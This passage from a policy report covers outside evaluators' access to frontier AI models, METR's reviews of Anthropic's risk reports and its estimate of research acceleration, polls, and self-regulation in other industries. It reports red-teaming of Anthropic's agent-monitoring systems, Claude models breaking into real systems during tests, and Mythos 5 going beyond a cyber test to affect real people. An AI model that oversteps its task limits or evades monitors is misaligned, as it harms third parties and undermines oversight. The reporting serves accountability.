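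| Unreleased models | A company's most capable model may be one that only its staff can use | METR, which saw test scores for Anthropic's but did not use the models |
| Internal use | Models can do damage, or speed up research, before anyone releases them | METR, at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI |
| Incidents | They show how safeguards fail in practice | The public, once a company or tester discloses them; METR has also studied some in detail |

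METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, appears in every row. Its access has grown quickly. Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts of its own report for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered the AI agents that four companies were using internally. According to METR's *Updates*, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new weaknesses. A similar exercise at OpenAI in the autumn found more weaknesses.

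Anthropic appears most often in this evidence because it has let outsiders see the most. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) credits the company with disclosing alarming information it could have withheld. Outsiders therefore know more about Anthropic's failings than about its rivals', but its rivals don't necessarily have fewer.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes regular reports arguing that the risk from its models is low. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of the February report on automated AI research and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about risk, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and earlier studies had shown that people are bad at estimating how much AI speeds them up.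 METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed what the August report said about the danger that models might pursue goals their developers never intended. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low as of July, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

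In threshold negotiations, the criticism of the evidence matters more than the agreement about the risk. If the models are safe mainly because they are weak, the same evidence will be worth less once they improve. Jurkovic and colleagues were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

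They worked only from the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review. It did neither.

### How fast is Anthropic improving its models?

METR's most detailed investigation covered the acceleration of AI research, for which Anthropic had twice redefined its threshold. It ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. It accepted no payment, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

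Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the old rate.

The published part of the case rests on an index that combines many tests. Scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, but other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and that it tentatively attributed about 80% of the increase to AI. If the pace has doubled, progress without AI's contribution would be about 1.2 times the old rate.

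In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that Anthropic had made one jump, with Mythos, and otherwise kept to its old pace. Anthropic's unreleased models make that argument much harder to sustain.

In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence they found most informative, so readers cannot check it. They were allowed to list important evidence that they could not discuss. Mowshowitz took this to mean the hidden case for acceleration was stronger than the published one. That may be so, but METR also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were very unsure how to interpret it.

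### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the rate of progress. In the public version of its August report, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought it more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

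The gap between 1.97 and 2 is trivial compared with a range of 1.1 to 2.9. But by leaving out Anthropic's doubt, the public wording made the company look more clearly below its threshold than its own staff believed it was. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

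On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic declared in its securities filing that the threshold had been met. It cited its overall pace and the models it expected to build, rather than anything it had observed from current models.

| Date in 2026 | Anthropic | METR | Legislators and the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 July, the date the August report covers | Had an unreleased model that it judged slightly more capable than Mythos 5 | Had reviewed the February report | Could study the released models |
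| August | Thought an acceleration above two was plausible | Began examining internal data on the 12th | Read that the factor was "not yet" two |
| 29 September, the White House accord | Had newer internal results | Was seven weeks into its investigation | Had the August wording and Amodei's warning that AI was speeding up its own development |
| 5 November | Had METR's findings and all the evidence | Had its findings and the evidence Anthropic had shared | Got METR's estimate without most of the key evidence |
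| 10 November | Expected future models to meet the threshold | Had seen forecasts of a future model's test scores and other measures | Learned that Anthropic considered the threshold met |

Government negotiators settled the accord five weeks before METR's estimate appeared, so they did not know the figure unless Anthropic had briefed them privately. Amodei's essay had told them that research was accelerating, but not by how much. A better number probably would not have changed the result, since the White House did not want a speed limit. The estimate would have been more useful to members of Congress who were trying to pass a law that month.

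Anthropic's decision to rely on expectations also limits what outsiders can check. They can in principle repeat a test, but they can't check a forecast about an unfinished model they have never seen. The same wording lets a cautious company declare a threshold met early and a less cautious one delay doing so. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought the threshold "has already been crossed" on her reading of the assessment and Anthropic's policy. Anthropic, METR and Cotra were applying the same definition, but the evidence was too loose to show which of them was right.

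The filing was also written mainly for investors, who may welcome fast progress. US securities law makes a company liable for misleading statements in such a filing, so investors had stronger legal protection against a careless claim than readers of the risk report did.

### When the developer doesn't know either

The developers themselves lacked some of the information that outsiders lacked. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during tests. It found three and published them in July. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, it found a set that its search had missed, which included a fourth case, seven months old. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

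METR's request therefore led Anthropic to learn more before METR had analysed anything. This supports the prediction of Pei's model that tests nobody has run deserve more attention than results a company withholds. A rule that only required developers to share what they knew would not have revealed the fourth incident, because Anthropic did not know about it.

Brinsa reports that in informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Research as a whole may speed up less, because a researcher who can set up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait for the computers to run it. The staff also did not agree on how much of the overall acceleration came from AI.

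### What governments can see

The UK's AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with their developers. It tested Claude Mythos 5 without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic builds into its general-release models, asking it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute published a report on 4 August. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations.

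This is good evidence that a government can publish unflattering results about a model it has no legal right to test. It doesn't reflect well on the institute's precautions, though, because the institute had deliberately left internet access on. That was its standard practice at the time, and it has since stopped.

In the United States, access is also voluntary. The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, depends on agreements with developers, so a company could refuse a test it expected to fail. Because the White House's review framework is secret, outsiders can't tell which abilities the government tests for or which results it would consider worrying.

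Only the European Commission can compel access to the models. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can request access to the model through a technical interface or to the source code. It can fine a company that refuses.

By mid-October the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly that month. The Next Web also reported that some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers this kind of testing. If they are right, the world's strongest legal power over AI models would not cover unreleased models, which outsiders know least about.

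The three governments also draw on some of the same expertise. METR is a partner of the British institute, belongs to a consortium run by CAISI's parent agency, NIST, and gives technical help to the EU's AI Office. Governments can therefore share what they learn about good testing, but if METR overlooks a problem, all three could overlook it too.

### Why developers keep secrets

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company does not publish everything relevant to safety because malicious actors could use some of it and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of training and compute. Anthropic said it redacted the November assessment because the information could help other developers speed up. A company would have reason to hide such details whether it was worried about a race or protecting its lead, so outsiders cannot tell from the redactions which motive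 was stronger. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

Security is also a reasonable concern, since every evaluator who holds confidential information is another target for attackers. METR reported in August that attackers had stolen a key giving access to public models and had later probed its systems. METR believes they accessed nothing sensitive.

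These are convincing reasons to withhold instructions that might help an attacker and training methods that a rival could copy. They don't explain why the August report left out the sentence about possibly exceeding a factor of two, from which a rival would have learned almost nothing.

### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic's main answer is to let a few outsiders see nearly everything and publish their conclusions. On 15 October it announced that it had begun giving METR's team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment and workspace. Under the new terms, Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. It can require redactions only in narrow, preset categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architectures, and METR may say publicly whether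 it thinks a redaction was justified.

The November assessment had begun under broader terms that let Anthropic redact any non-public information. The next assessment will be a better test of the arrangement, particularly if the evidence is again about training methods.

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside large banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejected the comparison because a bank cannot remove its supervisor, while Anthropic can end METR's access at any time. Gyges also argued that METR is too small and too close to the company. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies; an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. METR also acknowledges that it works from a research centre that hosts some of these employees.

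METR can answer part of this criticism. It has published findings that embarrassed Anthropic, and the $71 million in funding commitments it announced in August should let it hire. But it still lacks authority, which only a law could give it. Anthropic also works with the biosecurity group SecureBio and with Accenture, and holds that evaluators should not depend financially on the company they assess. Accenture may find that standard harder to meet than METR does, because it is a commercial partner of several model providers.

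Cotra wants evaluators to publish evidence as well as verdicts. She wrote *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) in a personal capacity six weeks before the November assessment. In it, she argues that companies' safety claims are too vague to verify and that more evidence about the risk itself is needed. Scientists outside the companies struggle to contribute to discussions of safety standards because they know so much less than the companies do. They also have less to gain from fast development, so she expects their participation would lead to different compromises between safety and speed.

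Cotra's proposal conflicts directly with Anthropic's redactions. She points out that developers mostly learn about one another's safety methods from public documents, which rarely contain enough detail to copy. Anthropic worries that detail would help rivals go faster. The same document could both spread safety methods and help rivals in this way. At present the developer decides what to cut, within whatever limits it has agreed to.

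### Access that a company cannot withdraw

Other proposals would give that decision to someone else. Mowshowitz endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Legislators could then read the full assessment without revealing its secrets to competitors, but they would need technical help to interpret it.

From 2028, Illinois will require yearly audits, which would not depend on a developer's goodwill. An auditor can check whether a company followed its framework, but that is of limited use if the framework contains a term, such as "dramatic acceleration", that can be read in several ways. Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, stressed that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, EconoTimes reports.

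Whistleblowers can reveal problems that no auditor thought to ask about. California's SB 53 already protects some employees who report catastrophic risks to the authorities. The OpenAI staff who raised security concerns before the Hugging Face break-in might have been able to alert a regulator while the company still had time to fix the problem, if they knew about the protection and trusted it.

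## What participants, experts and the public say

Drafts, membership lists and audits leave out most private conversations, so researchers have asked people in AI policy what they have seen. Pollsters have asked the public who should set the limits. The answers are good evidence of what people perceive and prefer, but they rarely show whether anyone's influence changed a text.

### The channels that policy experts see

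Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, describe 17 interviews from January and February 2024. One was with a current congressional staffer, one with a former staffer, five with academics and other researchers, and ten with people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. The interviewers showed interviewees a table of ways companies can influence policy, invited additions, and asked which ways were most relevant to AI.

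| Channel | Interviews that named it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Arguing that regulation would cost the US an AI race with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners and panels |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding university labs that also need companies' computing power |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding details of training data |
| Status | 7 | Dismissing critics as people who don't build AI |
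| Media capture | 7 | Paying for sponsored content |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | Promising campaign money to candidates who oppose regulation |
| Information overload | 1 | Sending an agency more comments than it can assess |
| Procedural obstruction | 1 | Slowing down a standards committee |

Interviewees worried that when companies announce their own thresholds, as Anthropic did with its Responsible Scaling Policy, they set the agenda for later regulation. There is some documentary evidence for this, since Stelling and colleagues found company precedents for most measures in the third draft of the EU Code of Practice.

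A researcher at a European think tank described industry attempts to raise the AI Act's compute threshold so that fewer models would count as advanced. This account is some evidence that companies wanted a higher threshold, but not that they influenced the final figure.

Most interviewees did not think that industry had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI. Wei and colleagues count industry influence as capture only if it leads to a result that harms the public interest, and the interviewees named 14 goals for regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, but no other goal did in more than seven. Two people could therefore agree on everything a company did and still disagree about whether it was capture.

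The interviewees mainly feared weak rules, or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation to hold back competitors, and two of those doubted it was happening. One thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered compared with "billion-dollar training runs". The other said AI developers had not yet succeeded commercially, a reason that is much weaker now. These views still count against David Sacks's suspicion that developers who asked for a slowdown in 2026 wanted protection from competition.

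The researchers chose interviewees partly through their own contacts and approached nobody who worked for a developer of general-purpose models at the time. With only 17 interviews, the difference between ten mentions and nine is not meaningful.

### Comparing perceptions with records

Lobbying records are consistent with what interviewees said about the scale of advocacy. According to figures that Wei and colleagues cite, industry employed 85% of the lobbyists working on AI issues in Washington in 2023. That year, 77% of senior European Commission officials' registered meetings on AI were with industry. These figures measure access, which may not reflect influence, since a company may lobby hardest when it is losing.

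News reports differ partly from the interviews. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues identified 249 instances of capture in news articles. The two most common categories were influence over how people discuss AI, which fits with agenda-setting ranking first in the interviews, and evading the law, for example through contentious interpretations of copyright or privacy rules.

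Wei and colleagues' table had no entry for evading the law, although one interviewee suggested that AI companies might copy Uber, which disrupted taxi regulation until cities had to legalise it. The table may therefore have steered people away from a common channel. News articles have a different bias, because lawsuits are easier to cover than private dinners.

Public comments provide a test of whether companies overwhelm regulators with technical material. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract the sources cited in 2,664 substantial comments on 40 US government proposals and requests for information about AI. Among comments of equal length, those from businesses cited less evidence than others. Universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and legal sources.

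This fits the interviews, in which only one person mentioned information overload. The nine interviews that mentioned information management don't necessarily conflict with it, because that channel consists largely of withholding information. A company that withholds its test results would look in this data like any other commenter that cites little. Companies can also give officials evidence in meetings, and citations don't show who paid for the research.

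Supplying evidence does not guarantee influence either. In their review of earlier work, Tran and colleagues describe a survey of 115 former officials of the US Environmental Protection Agency, who said they valued comments containing data and technical recommendations. They also describe a study of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they then rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups, apparently to make their rules easier to defend in court. A citation in a final rule is therefore not proof that a civil society group's comment changed the rule.

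### What it is like to take part

Several of Wei and colleagues' interviewees said that technical detail can exclude people. A former congressional staffer said that companies prefer to fight over technicalities, and compared this to arguing about military strategy using the military's own statistics, where "it feels like you're just losing". A British policy expert objected that this turns a political question, in which many groups have a stake, into a specialist one. Thresholds are especially prone to this problem because a debate about how much risk to accept can easily become one about which test to run.

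A policy executive at a European think tank thought the most important stage might be the one before a draft exists, when powerful companies could be more involved than others. Insiders' accounts of the Code of Practice describe a similar disadvantage for civil society groups, which got their own workshop only after the third draft.

Some evidence also comes from inside companies, though it concerns products rather than thresholds. Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025) surveyed 130 people who work on AI systems and interviewed ten of them for *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*. The researchers asked most questions about one specific system, so that people would describe what they had done rather than what they approved of. Companies consulted outsiders mainly for commercial reasons, such as pleasing customers and complying with the law, whereas official guidance recommends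 consultation partly to share decision-making power with the people a system affects.

If the same motives apply to safety frameworks, developers will consult civil society more when a law requires it than when a pledge encourages it. Whether they apply is very uncertain, because the researchers recruited 99 of the 130 participants through Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies, and few of those recruits are likely to have negotiated a safety threshold. Kallina and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which practitioners favoured public participation but rarely saw it in practice, often because of the time and money it takes.

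### What 51 to 78% of experts agreed with

*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) is the most relevant expert survey. It covered 27 safety measures, including "intolerable risk thresholds" set by a third party, such as a regulator or standards body. Companies would have to prepare to halt development and deployment immediately if a model crossed one.

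Between 51% and 78% of the 76 experts, depending on the risk, agreed that this measure "would effectively reduce" four risks: disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, weapons and other serious threats to public health, and discrimination. Respondents had to assume that the measure was "legally required, well-executed, and overseen by a competent regulator", which removes most of the reasons to doubt it. The figures show how many experts expected the measure to work, not how many supported taking the decision away from companies. Uuk and colleagues warn that agreement is not necessarily an endorsement.

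The question also combined two ideas, an outside party setting the limit and a company stopping when it crosses the limit. An expert could agree because of the second idea and be indifferent to the first. An earlier trial with 15 people described the measure without saying who would set the thresholds, and the measure was still the highest-rated of 37. Neither version asked experts to compare third-party thresholds with company-written ones.

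Other measures drew more agreement, with a range of 70% to 91% for incident reporting and 62% to 87% for outside audits before release. In their comments, experts found thresholds more useful for weapons and infrastructure than for discrimination or harm to democracy, where it is harder to define what counts as crossing one. Several doubted that a company would stop when its competitors had not.

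The researchers invited 303 experts, about 52 of them from industry. Only six of the industry experts completed the survey, a response rate of about 12%, compared with about 29% for non-profits. If industry had responded at the same rate as non-profits, there would have been about nine more answers. If all nine had disagreed with the measure, the range would have fallen to between 46% and 69%. The low industry response could therefore explain the majority at the bottom of the range, but not the one at the top.

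The experts in these studies also come from a small group. Wei took part in Uuk's survey, and Wei and colleagues thank Uuk for conversations and feedback. Uuk and at least five of the survey's named respondents joined the workshops that Raman and colleagues held for their recommendations on thresholds. Because of this overlap, agreement among the three studies does not amount to three independent confirmations.

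Uuk and colleagues hoped to inform the Code of Practice, and their paper is dated 14 November 2024, the day the Code's first draft appeared. One of them, Rishi Bommasani, was also involved in the Code, but the paper describes that involvement as unrelated to the study. The survey did not cover cost or political feasibility, so it can't explain why the Code still left companies to set their own limits.

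### Who the public wants to set the limits

Americans prefer government to companies when pollsters ask them to choose, but many are undecided.

| Poll, June 2026 | Question | Government | Companies | Unsure or no opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, 1,007 likely voters | Who should lead on safety standards? | 62% | 24% | 14% |
| Verasight, 1,690 adults | Who should have the final say in safety disputes? | 49% | 16% | 35% |
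| Verasight, same adults | Who do you trust more to judge whether an Anthropic model is safe? | 30% | 14% | 56% |

The first row comes from AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) and the others from Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026). More people decline to choose as the questions move from a general principle to a particular model. Support for government as the judge of a specific threshold may therefore be much less firm than the headline figures suggest.

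An experiment in seven countries found a weaker preference. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed 14,239 people in December 2025. Each respondent compared nine pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing and in war. The proposals varied at random in their aim (safety or innovation), their scope (national or international) and who would develop the rules ("government authorities" or "technology firms").

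People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that focused on safety than one that focused on innovation. Having government rather than firms develop the rules had only about a quarter of that effect, with people choosing roughly 51.5% of the proposals from governments and 48.5% of those from firms. People in China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States preferred that government develop the rules. Brazilians leaned slightly toward firms, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference.

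The experiment and the polls are compatible, because someone can prefer government when asked only who should make the rules and still care much more about what the rules are for. Much of the public might therefore accept thresholds written by companies if the thresholds looked strict. But Lundgren and Tallberg did not ask about thresholds or frontier models, and people may judge those differently from AI in the workplace.

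Question wording affects the results considerably. Support for federal oversight in the AI Policy Institute poll ranged from 59% to 78% across eight questions. The highest figure came from a question that offered a choice between mandatory standards, explicitly covering bioweapons and loss of human control, and no regulation, with users solely responsible for illegal activity. The institute, which is active in AI policy, recruited its sample from people who had signed up to take online surveys. A week later, Verasight found 89% support for independent review before release, compared with 71% for mandatory safety testing in the institute's poll. The proposals were different, but Verasight also reported no undecided answers to its question, while 16% were undecided on the institute's.

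Survey questions that force a choice can also hide the fact that some people want both options. Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project found majority support for government regulation, for companies working together on shared rules, and for independent testing. According to a memo by the campaign group Public Citizen (2026), 72% of respondents in that research wanted independent experts to run safety tests, and 80% wanted the government to keep safety rules even if AI developed more slowly.

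People can want the government to set limits on AI and still doubt its ability to do so. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that Democrats had become more doubtful than Republicans about the government's ability to regulate AI. Yet in the AI Policy Institute poll four months later, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to choose government-led standards, by 67% to 61%. Their doubts may be about the current administration rather than government in general.

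The public is also suspicious of industry's proposals. In Verasight's poll, 43% thought the rules AI companies had proposed for their own industry were mainly designed to benefit the companies, and only 9% thought they were mainly designed to protect the public. The first answer option also said that companies were shaping rules in ways that favour established firms. Few of Wei and colleagues' interviewees thought this likely in 2024. Some poll respondents may have chosen that option simply because they distrust the companies.

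Majority opinion matched the outcome of one recent dispute but not another. Only 16% of voters in the AI Policy Institute poll would bar states from regulating AI, and the Senate had rejected a moratorium on state rules in a public vote the year before. In the same poll, voters preferred required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%. Three months later, the White House accord, which did not need a vote, let companies choose their own auditors.

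## Results from other industries that negotiated their own limits

Polls show who people want to set limits on AI, but there is hardly any data on whose limits prevent harm. Chemical companies, banks and aircraft makers have worked for decades under limits that they helped write or check, and researchers and official inquiries have measured some of the results.

### Chemicals: a code without penalties

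In 1984 a gas leak from a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The industry's main US trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a code of more than 100 management practices that every member had to adopt. The code set no maximum level of pollution. Each company chose its own targets and assessed its own progress, and a decade later the association had not expelled any member for falling short.

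King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, studied 3,606 facilities from 1987 to 1996 to compare members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, with other companies. They used the toxic-release reports required by US law, weighted each chemical by its toxicity, and compared facilities with others of similar size in the same branch of the industry. Members were dirtier than comparable companies when the programme began, and they improved no faster afterwards. In some calculations they improved more slowly, but that result disappeared when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies. King and Lenox also warned that members might have looked dirtier at the start because they reported their emissions more carefully.

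Gamper-Rabindran and Finger pointed out in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* that controlling for fixed differences made the test weak, because the result then depended on the few companies that joined or left. They tried to separate the effect of joining from the effect of what kind of company joins. In the published version, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013), they estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%, while pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year.

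The best evidence in the programme's favour comes from the same two researchers. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) found that membership cut accidents by 69%, or 2.99 a year for every 100 plants. A second method gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents. Perhaps accidents fell and pollution did not because an explosion damages the company's own plant, while pollution mostly harms other people.

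The programme also seems to have protected the industry's reputation. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that an accident at one company harmed other chemical companies less after the programme started.

In 2005 the association began requiring certification by outside auditors. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible average effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities.

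The auditors checked whether a company had a system for setting and reviewing goals, not whether its emissions were low enough. The audits may also have had little left to improve, because government had tightened the limits while the industry's code stayed much the same. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), an early draft of the emissions study, reports that laws and regulations covered 13% of the programme's original activities in 1988 and 75% by 2002.

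### Negotiated rulemaking: promises of speed and peace

In negotiated rulemaking, a US agency asks companies, campaigners and other affected groups to agree on a draft rule before the usual public comment period. Congress endorsed the method in 1990. Supporters promised faster rules and fewer lawsuits. Coglianese (1997) tested both claims in *Assessing Consensus*. By the end of 1996, agencies had completed only 35 such rules, including 12 at the Environmental Protection Agency.

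| Measure | Negotiated EPA rules | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to a final rule | 1,013 days for 12 rules | 1,108 days for 150 substantial EPA rules |
| The same, counting three unfinished rules as if completed at the end of 1996 | 1,129 days | 1,108 days |
| Rules challenged in court | 6 of 12 | 26% of all EPA rules; 35% of significant rules under two major laws |

Earlier claims that negotiation saved 11 months rested on four rules that turned out to be unusually quick. Supporters also believed that 80% of ordinary EPA rules ended up in court, a figure Coglianese traced to speeches with no analysis behind them. Twelve negotiated rules are too few to show that negotiation causes lawsuits. If each had a 35% chance of being challenged, six or more would be challenged about one time in five. But the data don't support the claim that negotiation reduces lawsuits.

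Philip Harter, the lawyer who did most to develop negotiated rulemaking, called Coglianese's findings "meaningless". He argued that official notices made the process look longer than it was, and that a new clean air law, not the talks, had delayed one of the rules. Coglianese replied that he had counted only from each agency's announcement that it would negotiate, and that new laws delay ordinary rules too. Harter also maintained that negotiation produced better rules. In *Assessing the Advocacy of Negotiated Rulemaking* (2001), Coglianese answered that Harter had offered no credible evidence for this.

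Freeman and Langbein (2000), in *Regulatory Negotiation and the Legitimacy Benefit*, defended the method on other grounds, arguing that it makes rules more acceptable to the people who take part. Coglianese had seen early results from interviews by Langbein and another researcher, in which 85% of participants in negotiated rules and 76% in ordinary ones thought the benefits of taking part at least equalled the costs. The difference was not statistically significant. Environmental groups were less satisfied with negotiation than other participants were.

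Negotiating a rule gave people left out of the talks no reason to see it as more legitimate. For example, a trade association of fuel hauliers had no seat in talks on cleaner petrol. It sued over the rule and won a settlement in which the EPA agreed to revise it.

None of this shows whether negotiated rules were stricter or laxer, and one case shows how hard that is to judge. In 1991 the EPA proposed that a power plant near the Grand Canyon cut its sulphur emissions by 70%, averaged over 30 days. Environmental groups wanted 90%, averaged over three hours. In talks that the EPA arranged outside the formal procedure, the two sides settled on 90%, averaged over a year.

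The plant's owners accepted the percentage cut in emissions that the environmental groups wanted, in return for a much looser way of measuring it. In principle, the plant could run without controls for five weeks if it emitted nothing for the rest of the year. The deal was still expected to reduce pollution more overall than the EPA's proposal. The owners had reason to settle because the agency could have imposed its own rule, at an estimated cost of $2 billion.

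### Banking: letting the regulated party measure

Banks must fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, or capital, so that they can absorb losses. The Basel accords, which central banks and supervisors negotiate, set international minimums. The second accord, of 2004, let banks use their own models to estimate the risk of their loans, if supervisors approved the models. A lower estimate meant a bank needed less capital, which most banks prefer.

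*The limits of model-based regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) compared German banks' risk estimates with what happened to individual loans. Banks systematically underreported risk, and did so more when they had more to gain. An earlier version of the study put the gap between predicted and actual default rates at 0.5 to 1 percentage point. Behn and colleagues also found that banks charged higher interest on loans made under the new model-based approach, which suggests that the banks knew these loans were riskier than their models implied.

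The evidence is strong because it includes a comparison with actual defaults. Banks could fairly argue that a lower capital requirement alone does not show manipulation, since regulators wanted the models to lower capital for safe loans. *Banks Next Top Model* (2022), a study of American banks' trading risks, found a similar problem after regulators changed the rules to capture those risks better. Underreporting rose by 50%, while the risk banks reported fell by 35%.

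In 2017 the Basel Committee, which writes the accords, agreed that a bank's total risk-weighted assets may not fall below 72.5% of the figure that standard formulas produce. If the formulas give €100 billion and the bank's models give €50 billion, the bank must use €72.5 billion, and at the basic 8% requirement its minimum capital rises from €4 billion to €5.8 billion. This floor is crude, since it also binds a bank whose loans are safe, but banks can't lower it by adjusting their models.

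### Aviation: certification by the manufacturer's staff

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some employees of aircraft manufacturers approve designs on its behalf, because it has too few engineers to check everything and the manufacturers' engineers know the aircraft best.

In March 2017, the FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX as the twelfth variant of an existing aircraft, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020). One of the planes crashed in October 2018 and another in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down after a sensor gave false readings.

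Aviation rules set a strict limit, requiring the most dangerous failures to be extremely improbable, but Boeing assessed how dangerous an MCAS failure would be. It rated the failure as less than catastrophic, partly because it assumed that pilots would react quickly. Federal guidance allowed manufacturers to assume a response within four seconds. One of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator, and Boeing did not tell the FAA, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020).

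The House committee blamed Boeing's engineering assumptions and lack of openness, along with "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* reports that it also accused the agency of "regulatory capture". Democratic staff wrote the committee's report. An expert panel appointed by the transportation secretary reached a milder conclusion, finding the certification system effective and supporting continued delegation. Aviation's long-term safety record supports the panel's view, since flying became much safer over the decades in which the FAA delegated work.

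In December 2020, Congress let aircraft manufacturers' employees continue to act on the FAA's behalf but tightened the rules. Manufacturers must now disclose more about safety-critical systems, and the FAA has more control over which employees act for it.

### Conditions that went with better results

| Case | Who knew most | Threat of law | Who checked | How limits changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
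| Responsible Care | Companies, though the law made them report toxic releases | Grew as regulation expanded | Companies, then outside auditors from 2005 | Companies set their own; the law tightened |
| Negotiated EPA rules | Companies | Strong, as the agency could write the rule alone | The agency and the courts | Nobody measured this systematically |
| Bank capital | Banks | Rules already binding | Banks, using models that supervisors approved | Loosened for banks with their own models, then tightened by the floor |
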